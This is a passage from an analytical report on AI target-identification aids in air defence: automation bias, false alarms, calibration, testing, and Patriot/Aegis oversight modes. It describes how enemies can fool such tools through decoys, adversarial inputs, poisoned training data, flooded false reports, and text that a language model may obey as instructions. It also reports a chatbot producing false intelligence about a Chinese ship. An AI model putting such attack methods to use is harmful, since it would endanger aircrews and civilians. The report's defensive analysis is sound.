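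The cadets were much better at the task itself, getting 77% of practice answers right against 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for this, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets' greater skill at recognising aircraft may therefore explain part of the difference that the researchers attribute to better judgment about AI.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 44% and 45% of trials. They conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. This is doubtful because of how the trials seem to have been counted. They say they included only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, which makes about 524 trials with advice. The cadet percentages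 are based on 516 trials, so they must include nearly all of these. A cadet who was right from the start, and whose answer the AI confirmed, would count as having rejected good advice.

The figures allow a rough correction. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516 trials, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those. If their first answers were right 77% of the time, as they were during practice, about 199 of the 229 needed no change. The cadets would then have rejected correct advice in 30 of the 59 trials where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, or about half. If the time limit had lowered their accuracy to 65%, they would have done so in 61 of 90, or about two-thirds. The true rate is too uncertain to show whether cadets reject sound advice more or less often than the public does.

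The cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. The paper's summary statistics give higher overall switching rates than its text, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, but the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other in the experiment. The cadets were right to care about testing, but relying on a manufacturer's test results would mislead them if those results were exaggerated.

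The participants were cadets, who are still students, and a quiz that takes about 12 minutes is very different from a watch in a combat information centre. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants without advice had no chance to revise their answers.

### The Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025, the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) trials tested software that proposes responses to battlefield problems. Colonel Ohlund's speed figures, including the 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, came from these trials.

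The software produced about 300 solutions for each problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read them all, so the software must also discard most of them, and the officer has to trust it to discard the right ones. The count doesn't show how many of the solutions a commander could have used.

The figures also come from the service that is developing the technology. They would be much more informative if an outside evaluator asked experienced officers to judge human and machine plans without telling them which were which.

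### Can a person and an aid beat either alone?

Whether an operator and a good aid do better together than either would alone depends on how the operator handles their disagreements. Suppose that an aid identifies 90% of contacts correctly, an operator identifies 80%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 contacts, on average, both are right about 72 and both are wrong about 2. They disagree about the other 26, and the aid is right about 18 of those. The pair will therefore do better than the aid alone only if the operator settles more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly.

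| When they disagree, the operator | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| keeps their own answer | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| follows the aid half the time, at random | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| always follows the aid | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| labels the contact "unknown" | 72% | 2% | 26% |

An operator who chooses arbitrarily when to override the aid does worse than the aid alone. To do better than the aid, the operator must be right in more than half of the overrides. This is possible if the operator has information that the aid lacks, such as a radio call from a returning pilot or word that the IFF equipment has been unreliable all week.

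The last row shows a better approach, in which the crew uses the aid as a second opinion and looks for more evidence before firing if its label differs from their own. Wrong labels fall from 10% to 2%, but a quarter of the contacts remain unresolved. A crew on patrol could accept this, but one under a saturation attack might not have time to investigate so many.

This benefit shrinks when the operator and the aid rely on the same evidence, such as a silent transponder, because they will often be wrong about the same contacts. Suppose both are wrong on 8% of contacts instead of 2%, while each is as accurate as before. Holding back when they disagree then still leaves 8% of contacts mislabeled, which is hardly better than always following the aid.

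None of the experiments described above tests the premise directly, which would require measuring the crew alone, the aid alone and the two together on the same contacts. The Navy's display produced its own threat assessment of each track, but Morrison and colleagues did not report how accurate those assessments were without the officers. The rifle-mounted aid can't decide by itself what to do about an "unknown". The AI in the aircraft quiz was designed to be right only half the time. The evidence supports the narrower claim that a good display helps experienced officers notice dangerous tracks sooner. It is still unknown whether crews shoot down fewer friendly aircraft when they have an AI identification aid.

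### Which displays help

The evidence most directly supports telling operators how reliable an aid is. It comes from the study of the rifle-mounted aid and, less directly, from the study of cadets. Both results suggest that people use this information when they have it, so a false or outdated figure would do real damage.

Conflicting evidence is harder to present. The Navy officers thought the list of evidence helped substantially when data was ambiguous and they had time to read it, but they found the mostly text parts of the display harder to use than the graphical ones. A simple mark showing that sources disagree would probably suit a crew with only seconds left better than a list. Several officers also asked to be able to override the display's priorities and threat assessments, because they reasoned further from their own conclusions about a track.

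More explanation isn't always better. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to argue that the best designs prompt people to check the machine's output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

**Giving advice after the person's first judgment** seems a good way to prompt such checking. It makes the operator look at the evidence first and keeps their judgment more independent of the AI's, which makes a disagreement more informative. Horowitz and Kahn's study and the West Point study both used this order for every participant, so they can't show that it works better than giving the advice first.

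Asking operators to enter a judgment before they see the advice could also do harm. In the early TADMUS tests, officers tended to keep their first assessment of a track despite new information, and entering it might make them less willing to change it. At 7 to 10 seconds for each first judgment, as in the aircraft quiz, an operator would also need three and a half to five minutes for 30 contacts. A crew could reasonably reserve this step for the few contacts it might fire at, if there is enough warning to use it at all.

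## How do the tools fail, and how can an enemy make them fail?

If nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very accurate tool can be wrong most of the time when it labels something hostile. Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 had nine enemy missiles to engage among 41,000 coalition flights.

### Rare enemies and frequent false alarms

Suppose that a tool had watched that whole campaign, caught all nine missiles and wrongly labelled only 0.1% of the friendly flights hostile. It would have produced

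41,000 × 0.001 = 41 false alarms,

so only 9 of its 50 hostile labels, or 18%, would have been right. The result depends heavily on the false-hostile rate:

| False-hostile rate | False alarms | Hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 410 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 41 | 18% |
| 0.01% | 4 | 69% |
| 0.001% | 0.4 | 96% |

For nine in ten hostile labels to be right, the tool could make only one mistake in 41,000 flights. Even this calculation understates the problem, because it assumes only one chance of error per flight. If a jet passes five batteries, five copies of the tool could each make a mistake.

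The same tool would do very well in a mass attack. If 700 drones and missiles arrive while 1,000 friendly flights are in the air, a false-hostile rate of 0.1% produces one false alarm, and more than 99% of the hostile labels are correct. A crew that learned to trust the tool in such an attack would be badly misled on a quiet night, even though the software had not changed.

Engineers can make the tool stricter about labeling objects hostile, but then it misses more real threats. If a stricter setting cut the 41 false alarms to four but missed one of the nine missiles, two-thirds of its hostile labels would be right. The damage from the missed missile could still outweigh that gain, depending on what it hit.

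### What a second check adds

Suppose a second check confirms 95% of real missiles and wrongly confirms 5% of friendly flights. If its mistakes are independent of the first tool's, even this mediocre check removes all but about two of the 41 false alarms, and the share of hostile labels that are right rises from 18% to 81%.

The benefit shrinks quickly if the same thing can mislead both checks. The table shows the effect when some of the first tool's false alarms have a cause that always misleads the second check too, and the second check judges the rest independently.

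| False alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left | Hostile labels that are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 81% |
| 10% | 6 | 59% |
| 50% | 22 | 28% |
| All | 41 | 17% |

In the last row, having the second check is slightly worse than not having it, because it removes no false alarms and fails to confirm some real missiles.

The most obvious reason for two tools to make the same error is that they share a sensor. If a radar's bearings are wrong, two programs that use its tracks will calculate the same wrong path, even if their methods differ. Shared gaps in training data have a similar effect. Two neural networks from different companies may both misjudge a rare type of aircraft because neither company had recordings of it.

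A low overall error rate is therefore weak evidence that a second check will be useful. A buyer needs to know how often the check is wrong when the first tool is wrong, and can find out only by running both on the same contacts.

Even a truly independent check has about a 37% chance of failing to confirm at least one of nine missiles. The crew needs a rule for that case, and it shouldn't treat an unconfirmed missile as harmless.

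### Unfamiliar conditions

The false-alarm rate in these examples was constant, but a learned model's real rate changes with conditions. The ADS-B detector that Ying and colleagues trained only on invented aircraft missed almost all replayed recordings, and the image recognition in Volkov and colleagues' simulation became less accurate in fog and rain. Engineers can at least expect fog and collect examples of it.

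Radar signals are harder to prepare for. A modern radar can change its signal through software, and armed forces keep some modes secret in peacetime so that an enemy first meets them in war. Training data recorded in peacetime therefore won't include those modes.

The way many classifiers calculate their confidence makes this worse. The model gives each type it knows a raw score, then converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. The usual formula, called softmax, is

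confidence in one type = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all known types.

A classifier trained to recognize missiles, fighters and airliners might give a familiar missile raw scores of 12, 7 and 6 for those three classes. It might give a new kind of drone, which resembles none of them, scores of 2, −3 and −4. The formula that converts scores to confidence depends only on the differences between them, which are the same for both objects, so the classifier labels both as missiles with 99% confidence.

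Converting the raw scores to percentages removed the warning that the signal might be unfamiliar. Software can keep that warning by reporting "unknown" when no raw score reaches a set minimum, or when the signal is too far from anything in the training data. Engineers can test this by leaving one type of aircraft or radar out of the training data and counting how often the finished model labels it "unknown", but the result covers only the types they thought to leave out. A model can also give high raw scores to a type that was not in its training data, so a minimum score won't catch every unfamiliar signal.

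### Confidence that doesn't match the results

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated tool labels 1,000 contacts with 95% confidence each, about 950 of the labels are correct.

Poor calibration can make a reasonable firing rule dangerous. In an earlier example, a shot made sense only if the track was at least 91% likely to be hostile. If a tool gives 95% to tracks that are hostile only 80% of the time, a crew following that rule will fire at tracks that fall well short of the 91% threshold.

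Engineers often correct overconfidence by dividing all the raw scores by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of examples. Dividing the scores of 12, 7 and 6 by two lowers the confidence in "missile" from 99% to 88%. This takes little computation and often works well on data like the examples. But confidence in "missile" also falls to 88% for the unfamiliar drone, so the correction doesn't help distinguish it from a real missile.

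A tool can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about one group. Suppose that of the 1,000 contacts it identifies with 95% confidence, 900 are airliners and 100 are returning military jets. If it is right about 882 of the airliners and 68 of the jets, it is right about 950 contacts and looks perfectly calibrated, although it is wrong about nearly a third of the jets. The maker should report calibration separately for the groups that matter, such as friendly jets with no IFF reply.

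### Too little data from real wars

Wars produce few examples of the events a tool most needs to recognise. Even if a tool had detected all nine missiles in Iraq, its true detection rate could have been as low as 72%, because a tool with that rate would still have a 5% chance of detecting all nine.

Wartime labels are also unreliable. When a crew destroys a contact at night over the sea, nobody may recover the wreckage, and the recording may be archived as "hostile" because the crew fired at it. A model trained on such records learns to repeat the crew's judgements, including the mistakes. If the Gettysburg's first missile had missed and the pilots had never reported it, the cruiser's log might have added a Navy jet to the training data labelled as a cruise missile.

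Engineers fill the gaps with synthetic data, which gives them as many labelled attacks as they want, but those attacks behave as the engineers expect an enemy to behave. If an archive marked each label as "confirmed by wreckage", "confirmed by the pilot" or "crew's judgement only", engineers could remove the doubtful records. The archive would then be smaller but probably more useful.

### One error in many places

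Software can spread a mistake much further than a person can. Suppose each of 60 batteries has a 1% chance of misidentifying a certain kind of aircraft. If the crews judge independently, the chance that ten or more make the mistake is less than one in a billion. If all 60 use the same model, there is a 1% chance that every battery makes the mistake. The average number of mistaken batteries is 0.6 in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would not show the difference.

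Commanders can limit this by installing updates on a few units first and by keeping at least one check that doesn't use the common model. The network also needs a way to correct labels it has already shared. If a ship changes a track from "hostile" to "friend", the correction should reach every unit that adopted the first label and any software that used it to produce another result.

Corrections don't always reach the databases used for targeting. The analyst's 2019 note about the Iranian school in Minab had not reached the target database when US forces struck the building in late February 2026, killing an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blamed people, although the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets in that war. Former military leaders told Semafor that planners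 would have chosen such a site in advance from intelligence and satellite images, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. Whoever was at fault, a better model would have made the same mistake if it had relied on the same outdated database.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military began planning to intercept the ship. In September, Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN that the claim was false and came from an analyst's use of AI (*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, 2026).

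The analyst, who worked for US special operations command, had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Decision-makers are used to treating reports in that format as reliable, according to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*.

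Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked closer and found out how the analyst had produced the report. One of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war".

No official had publicly confirmed this account when CNN published it. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the information about the manifest originated, did not respond to CNN's questions. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four anonymous sources described the move to intercept the ship, and two of them described the boarding party. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

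Many other outlets carried the story, including The Straits Times in *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), but they were relaying CNN's report. Counting them as separate confirmation would be like counting one missing IFF reply twice. CNN's four sources are better evidence, though some may have learned of the incident from the same briefing or colleague.

If the account is right, the second use of AI did at least as much harm as the first. In a standard report, the chatbot's answer looked as if people had already checked it, whereas on an analyst's screen it would have looked like something to check. If the report had marked which statements came from a chatbot and attached the original manifest, any reader could have compared those statements with the manifest. A track label shared over Link 16 can also mislead by looking as if someone has already checked it.

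Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* reports that officials told CNN the government had no single standard for verifying these systems' output. Several sources also said younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools without enough scrutiny. This fits Wharton research, described by Defense One (2026), in which users of language models spent less and less time checking the results.

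The officials had time for a final check because a ship moves slowly, but a crew with 49 seconds to launch would not have. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that China or anyone else tried to deceive the chatbot.

### How an enemy can cause errors

An enemy who understands a tool's weaknesses can provoke the mistakes it would otherwise make only occasionally.

**Decoys** are the oldest method. A decoy only has to match a real weapon in the features the defender's sensors measure, so it can cost far less. The best defense is a different kind of sensor, because an object that resembles a missile on radar may look different to an infrared camera. Watching for longer also helps, since a decoy may not move like a real weapon throughout its flight.

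However, software that sorts decoys from weapons creates a new risk. If it wrongly dismisses 5% of real missiles as decoys, then in an attack with 20 real missiles the crew will ignore one on average. An enemy can try to cause this error by making real missiles resemble decoys. Crews should therefore use a "probable decoy" label to decide which targets to engage first, but be slow to ignore something heading for people because of that label.

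**Manipulated inputs** exploit the way a learned model adds up evidence. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 measurements by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and adds the results. If random noise changes each measurement by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.03. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that they all move the total the same way, it moves by 1. Changes that would be harmless as random noise can therefore change the label the model assigns. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

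This is much harder in the field than in a laboratory. The attacker needs to know the model or have a similar one, and can't control exactly what reaches a moving receiver through weather and other signals. Engineers can make a model more resistant by including manipulated examples in its training, though this often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary data. The radar track is another defence, because altering a signal doesn't change how an aircraft flies.

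**Corrupted training data** damages a tool before it reaches the crew. Military models are particularly vulnerable because many of their training examples are recordings of enemy equipment. The enemy controls what that equipment transmits and can behave misleadingly when it knows someone is recording. An insider or a compromised supplier could also change the labels.

An ordinary accuracy test is unlikely to reveal that corrupted training data has made a model wrong about one rare signal. If that signal accounts for 50 of 100,000 test examples, getting them all wrong lowers accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. If the signal is missing from the test set, accuracy doesn't fall at all. Engineers should therefore record where each example came from, limit how much any one source can contribute, and have people examine new types of signal before training on them. They also need a trusted older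 version of the model to return to.

**False data from many sources** can overwhelm a tool that treats each report as fresh evidence. Return to the silent contact from the earlier example, with odds of 1.2 to 1 that it is hostile. An enemy arranges for ten false reports to appear in public feeds, and the software lets each one double the odds. The odds become

1.2 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1,229 to 1,

so the contact now appears 99.9% likely to be hostile. If the software instead lets all public feeds together change the odds by no more than a factor of three, the probability can't rise above 78%, however many false reports arrive. The same limit works in the other direction and stops false reports from pushing the probability below 29%.

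Such a limit also discards some good evidence, because ten genuine, independent reports would together count for no more than a factor of three. That loss is acceptable for sources that anyone can write to. Encrypted sources should have a looser limit, but they still need one because an enemy may capture a radio or its keys.

A language model that reads messages and airspace notices may also follow instructions contained in text from outside, as if its user had given them. The safest design lets the model point operators to messages but not change a track's identity.

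An enemy may also set off alarms until the crew stops paying attention to them. Software that groups related alerts should still show when a source has produced an unusual number of them, because that may be the first sign of an attack.

### How much testing is enough

Even a tool with no enemy to worry about needs a great deal of testing before anyone can call its errors rare. If a tool has a true failure rate p, the chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect result:

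(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95% upper limit. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials, and two raise it to about 63,000. To support the rate of 1 in 41,000 from the start of this section, a tool would need about 123,000 trials without a failure.

Live firing can't come close to these numbers. The US Army's main test of its IBCS command system included three missile flight tests. If a system succeeds in all three such tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 63%. (The 3/n shortcut doesn't work for so few trials.) Live tests are still worth their cost, mainly because they can show whether a simulation run thousands of times resembles reality.

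The trials must also be independent and representative. Large totals often mislead because the trials don't meet these conditions. Thirty thousand radar sweeps of one aircraft are closer to one trial than to 30,000. If a test covers 30,000 flights on 30 nights, and the worst failures depend on something that affects a whole night, such as broken IFF equipment, the test has only 30 trials of that condition. Even if the tool never failed in the test, it could still fail on nearly one night in ten.

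Testers need to count results for rare situations separately. If 1% of the 30,000 test flights are friendly jets returning with no IFF reply, the test contains 300 of them. Identifying all 300 correctly shows only that the tool probably misidentifies fewer than 1% of such jets. The Gettysburg's jets were in that situation, and a buyer should care more about this 1% limit than about the 1 in 10,000 limit for all flights.

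### Simulation and recordings

Simulation is the only practical way to run tens of thousands of attacks. It also lets engineers stage events too dangerous to try with real aircraft and change one condition at a time to see what makes the tool fail. But a simulated attack includes only the faults and tactics that someone put into it.

In a study published in August 2026, Sun Shengzhi of the China Coast Guard Academy and colleagues built a computer war game in which a coastguard vessel protects fishing boats from foreign vessels. Their AI system judged whether a vessel was passing through, fishing or trying to harass the coastguard. It was right 89.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the existing rule-based system, according to Marine Insight's *Chinese AI system cuts simulated coastguard weapons use risk*.

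In the war game, a program assigned each vessel an intention, and the AI system was better than the rules at recovering those intentions. Real captains with the same intentions might behave differently, and they might change their behaviour after learning what the system looks for. The AI also cut the risk of using weapons to zero in the simulation, but the true risk could be higher. Zero cases in 300 runs, for instance, would be consistent with a true rate of 1%.

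Replayed recordings contain real noise, equipment faults and human behaviour. Engineers can run a tool on the data from past shootdowns and see whether it would have warned the crew. They can also give two versions of the tool identical data, which no live test allows.

However, a recorded aircraft can't respond if the tool recommends another IFF query or a radio warning, so the test can't show whether the recommendation would have helped. Many recordings also lack the raw signals that some tools need. If engineers adjust the tool until it handles the famous shootdowns correctly, those cases have become training data and can no longer serve as a test.

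Running a tool in the background on ships and batteries during ordinary duty would supply many more cases. The software would label each contact without showing the crew the labels, and engineers would later compare them with flight records. Nearly all the aircraft are known to be friendly or civilian, so this would measure the false-hostile rate well. A ship that tracks 300 flights a day would reach 30,000 in 100 days. Many of those flights would be the same airliners on the same routes, and few would involve jamming or an attack, so the result would apply only to quiet days.

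### Testing again after every update

After engineers retrain a model, the old test results come from a version the crew no longer uses. Training a model on a new signal can change how it responds to signals it already recognised, sometimes for the worse.

Average accuracy can again hide dangerous errors. Suppose both versions process the same 30,000 recorded tracks, and the new one corrects 40 old errors and makes 10 new ones. It is more accurate overall, but all 10 new errors could be airliners labelled hostile. Engineers should examine every track on which the versions disagree. In this example there are only 50, few enough to check by hand.

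Fast retraining is a selling point. Lockheed Martin, for example, reported that it took a few minutes in Project Overwatch. Retesting could be nearly as fast, since a computer that replays 100 tracks a second gets through 30,000 in five minutes. Finding independent examples of the new signal is harder. If all the recordings come from one flight, engineers can test whether the model recognises the same emitter on the same flight, but not whether it will recognise another emitter of the same type from a different angle, or confuse it with a friendly one.

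Repeated testing on the same recordings also makes a pass weaker evidence that a version is safe. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing by luck and engineers submit 20 of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. An independent body should therefore hold some recordings back from the developers, count how many versions they submit, and replace the recordings from time to time.

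Commanders can deploy an urgent update before it has passed the full set of tests if they restrict what it can do. A model newly trained on a signal could alert operators to a "possible new emitter" while the older, tested version continues to supply the evidence for identification. The new version would influence firing decisions only after it had passed all the tests.

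## What can human oversight achieve when there are only seconds to decide?

A crew can share the decision to fire with a machine in three basic ways. A person can approve each shot, the machine can fire unless a person stops it, or people can set limits beforehand and let the machine fire within them. The checks a person can make depend heavily on what is approaching.

### One missile and one unknown aircraft

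The low-flying missile in the earlier example leaves the crew 49 seconds before they must launch an interceptor. An unknown aircraft that appears 100 km away and flies towards the ship at 250 m/s leaves more time. To stop it 40 km out, before it could release a weapon, the crew must launch the same type of interceptor when the aircraft is 50 km away, which leaves 200 seconds. In both cases the software needs perhaps 10 seconds to form a reliable track.

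**If a person approves each shot**, they have 39 seconds to decide about the missile. They can send an IFF query, see that the object is flying 5 m above the water at 300 m/s, and perhaps ask one question over a voice circuit. The height is good evidence that it is a missile, because very few aircraft fly that low. They have 190 seconds to decide about the aircraft, which is enough time to test the ship's IFF on a known friend, look up the airline schedule, call the aircraft by radio, ask another ship what its screen shows, and watch whether the aircraft turns.

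**If the system fires unless stopped**, it can launch an interceptor after 10 seconds and hit the missile about 19 seconds later, 19 km from the ship. The person has 29 seconds to object, but the interceptor is already in the air for about the last 19. Firing without waiting for approval leaves the crew 20 seconds to see whether the first shot missed and to launch another. If each interceptor succeeds 70% of the time, the second shot raises the chance of stopping the missile to 91%.

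The same setting works badly for the aircraft. The interceptor would reach it after 88 seconds, before a pilot who took two minutes to answer the radio had replied. Engineers could program the system to wait until the last moment, which would give the operator the same 190 seconds as before. The two arrangements would then differ only when the operator does nothing, whether from confusion, being busy or being cut off. In that case, the system holds fire under the first arrangement and shoots under the second.

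**If people set limits beforehand**, they might allow the system, for the next four hours, to fire at anything flying below 30 m, faster than 250 m/s and toward the ship from a hostile coast. Nobody checks anything during the 49 seconds, but officers can spend an hour before the watch working out whether a friendly or civilian aircraft could fit that description. The unknown aircraft is too high to fit it, so the system leaves that decision to a person.

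| Arrangement | Missile | Unknown aircraft | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person approves | One query, height and speed, perhaps one call | Equipment test, schedule, radio call, second opinion | System holds fire |
| Person can stop it | Obvious errors, within 29 seconds | Obvious errors, within 88 seconds | System fires |
| Limits set beforehand | Only the limits, hours earlier | The same as for approval, if it is outside the limits | System fires only inside the limits |

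Only tight limits protect people. The Patriot criteria for anti-radiation missiles were loose enough that a Tornado met them. Limits also go out of date, as they could have on the night commanders reassigned the jets that the Gettysburg later fired on. Limits should expire after a few hours, and the software should suspend them when friendly aircraft change their plans or the IFF fails a test.

One way to combine the arrangements is to allow automatic fire against missiles and require human approval for aircraft. This is safer if the rule uses measured height, speed and direction instead of the label "missile", provided that the measurements are sound. In three of the five shootdowns the crew had mistaken an aircraft for a missile, so a rule that relied on the label would have given those aircraft the least protection.

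### How the Army ran Patriot and the Navy ran Aegis

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compared two American systems that offer nearly the same choices. Their report, for the Georgetown research centre CSET, matches the modes as follows:

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
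| System identifies tracks | Identification doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| System picks out threats, person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| System fires, person can halt it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The two services used these modes very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, partly because a ballistic missile leaves so little time to respond. Training emphasised drills, and the Army regarded Patriot as a success in the 1991 Gulf War. Operators learned to react quickly and trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, a person confirmed the shot on a wrongly identified track, so the approval step did not prevent the error.

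The Navy gave more of the work to people. Several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, even when the system can do it automatically. The Vincennes crew still misread correct data. A 1991 training manual warned sailors that the IFF equipment might be faulty. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create or reduce automation bias, but that neither approach removes the risk.

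The manual is a weaker example of healthy scepticism than they suggest. In the passage they quote, it also tells crews to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives. A sailor who distrusted the equipment as taught could still follow that instruction and shoot down a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The comparison can't show which service's approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of incidents and the crews had different jobs. Patriot batteries in Iraq were guarding against ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes was in a gun battle near a civil airway. An Aegis ship can also assign many more people to identification than a Patriot shelter can.

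### What John Hawley learned from Patriot

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system from the 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where hardly any friendly aircraft could have been in the way. Patriot applied the same logic in much lower and busier skies, and its automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision. Hawley warned about this kind of automation in a 1992 paper and urged the Army to be cautious, without success.

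After the Tornado shootdown in 2003, commanders tried to add a human check by putting the launchers on standby but leaving the system in automatic mode, so that nothing could launch until somebody had taken a second look. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found a Navy F/A-18 instead.

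The second look failed because one command both prepared the launchers and released them. Engineers later gave Patriot a feature called Weapon Safe. When it is switched on, an operator must explicitly consent to each engagement. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes the feature as a step back from full automation.

Commanders also overcorrected after the second shootdown. The Air Force let Patriot fire only with its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that authorisation, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, though luckily no more missiles came.

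The Army worried most about vigilance. Major General Michael Vane, who led its air-defence branch, asked the laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer was that people watch a reliable machine poorly, and when something goes wrong they first have to work out what has been happening. He thinks it is often unreasonable to expect them to do this dependably. If the crew is poorly trained, an automated system is fully automatic in practice, whatever mode it is set to.

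Training can help, but Hawley argues that extra drills are not enough and that crews need difficult and unfamiliar cases, experienced instructors and years in the same job. His team demonstrated such a course with soldiers from a working Patriot unit and reported good results, but the Army did little to restructure its training around it. The Army did add cases like those of 2003 and teach operators to question the system's labels, but similar mistakes continued in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

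Hawley had warned the Army before the shootdowns, so he had some interest in reading them as proof that he was right. But the Army's board of inquiry also criticised the rote drills, and the Pentagon's head of operational testing later said Patriot demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. CSET's comparison is less independent, because part of its account of the Army shares wording with Hawley's work. Hawley's observations end in 2017, and Patriot training may have improved since.

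### What commanders, researchers and humanitarian bodies want

Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of the US Army's Space and Missile Defense Command, wants a system that identifies a threat, chooses the interceptor and fires without involving a person. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said in Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says*. He wants this because drone swarms are growing, which would leave operators no time to approve every shot. The headline makes him sound less careful than he was, because he also wanted the system to be accurate and trustworthy, with more sensors and people behind it.

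Defense One cites the Navy's Phalanx gun as a precedent, since it has long fired at fast incoming objects without human approval. Phalanx defends a ship at very short range, usually over open water. A drone defence near a city must avoid airliners and police helicopters and account for falling debris, so the Navy's experience doesn't easily apply.

American doctrine is moving in Gainey's direction. A revision approved in April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed, describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is about current practice, so it can be consistent with a doctrine that describes future systems.

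In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo covers approval for buying and fielding equipment and leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, so the instruction does not appear to be permission to shoot sooner. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November.

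Several researchers object to nominal human checks. According to Oliverio, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She argued that the person often lacks the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, thought the debate should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on how it fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

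A nominal check can be worse than none if it persuades a commander to accept a looser system. Commanders who believe that operators will catch mistakes may permit broad criteria, which they would have reason to tighten if they knew that nobody would catch the mistakes.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign also want binding rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), they warn of unlawful killings and weaker accountability. The ICRC has treated decision support separately, arguing that such tools should support human judgement, not replace it, which requires enough time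 and information to question the output.

These groups disagree less about missiles than it may seem. Hawley accepts near-autonomous fire against a mass of ballistic missiles, because a crew that insists on approving each shot could be overwhelmed. The restrictions the ICRC calls for would also allow some systems that fire at objects. A sky that contains both drones and aircraft with people aboard is a harder case. Gainey's plan works there only if the software can positively identify a threat, and nobody has published a false-hostile rate from a fielded system to show that it can.

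### Warning against a shot, or urging one

A tool can warn the crew when they are about to fire at a doubtful target, or when they are holding fire on something that looks dangerous. These two kinds of tool could do very different amounts of harm, even if they ran the same software with the same error rates.

Suppose a crew is about to fire on 100 contacts, of which 90 are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft. A warning tool flags 80% of the friendly aircraft and mistakenly flags 10% of the missiles, so it raises 17 warnings, eight of them correct. If the crew pauses at each warning and uses the pause well, it avoids firing on eight friendly aircraft.

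The nine false warnings have a price. In the worst case, each pause uses up the time for a second interceptor, so a missile's chance of getting through rises from 9% to 30%. Across nine missiles this adds

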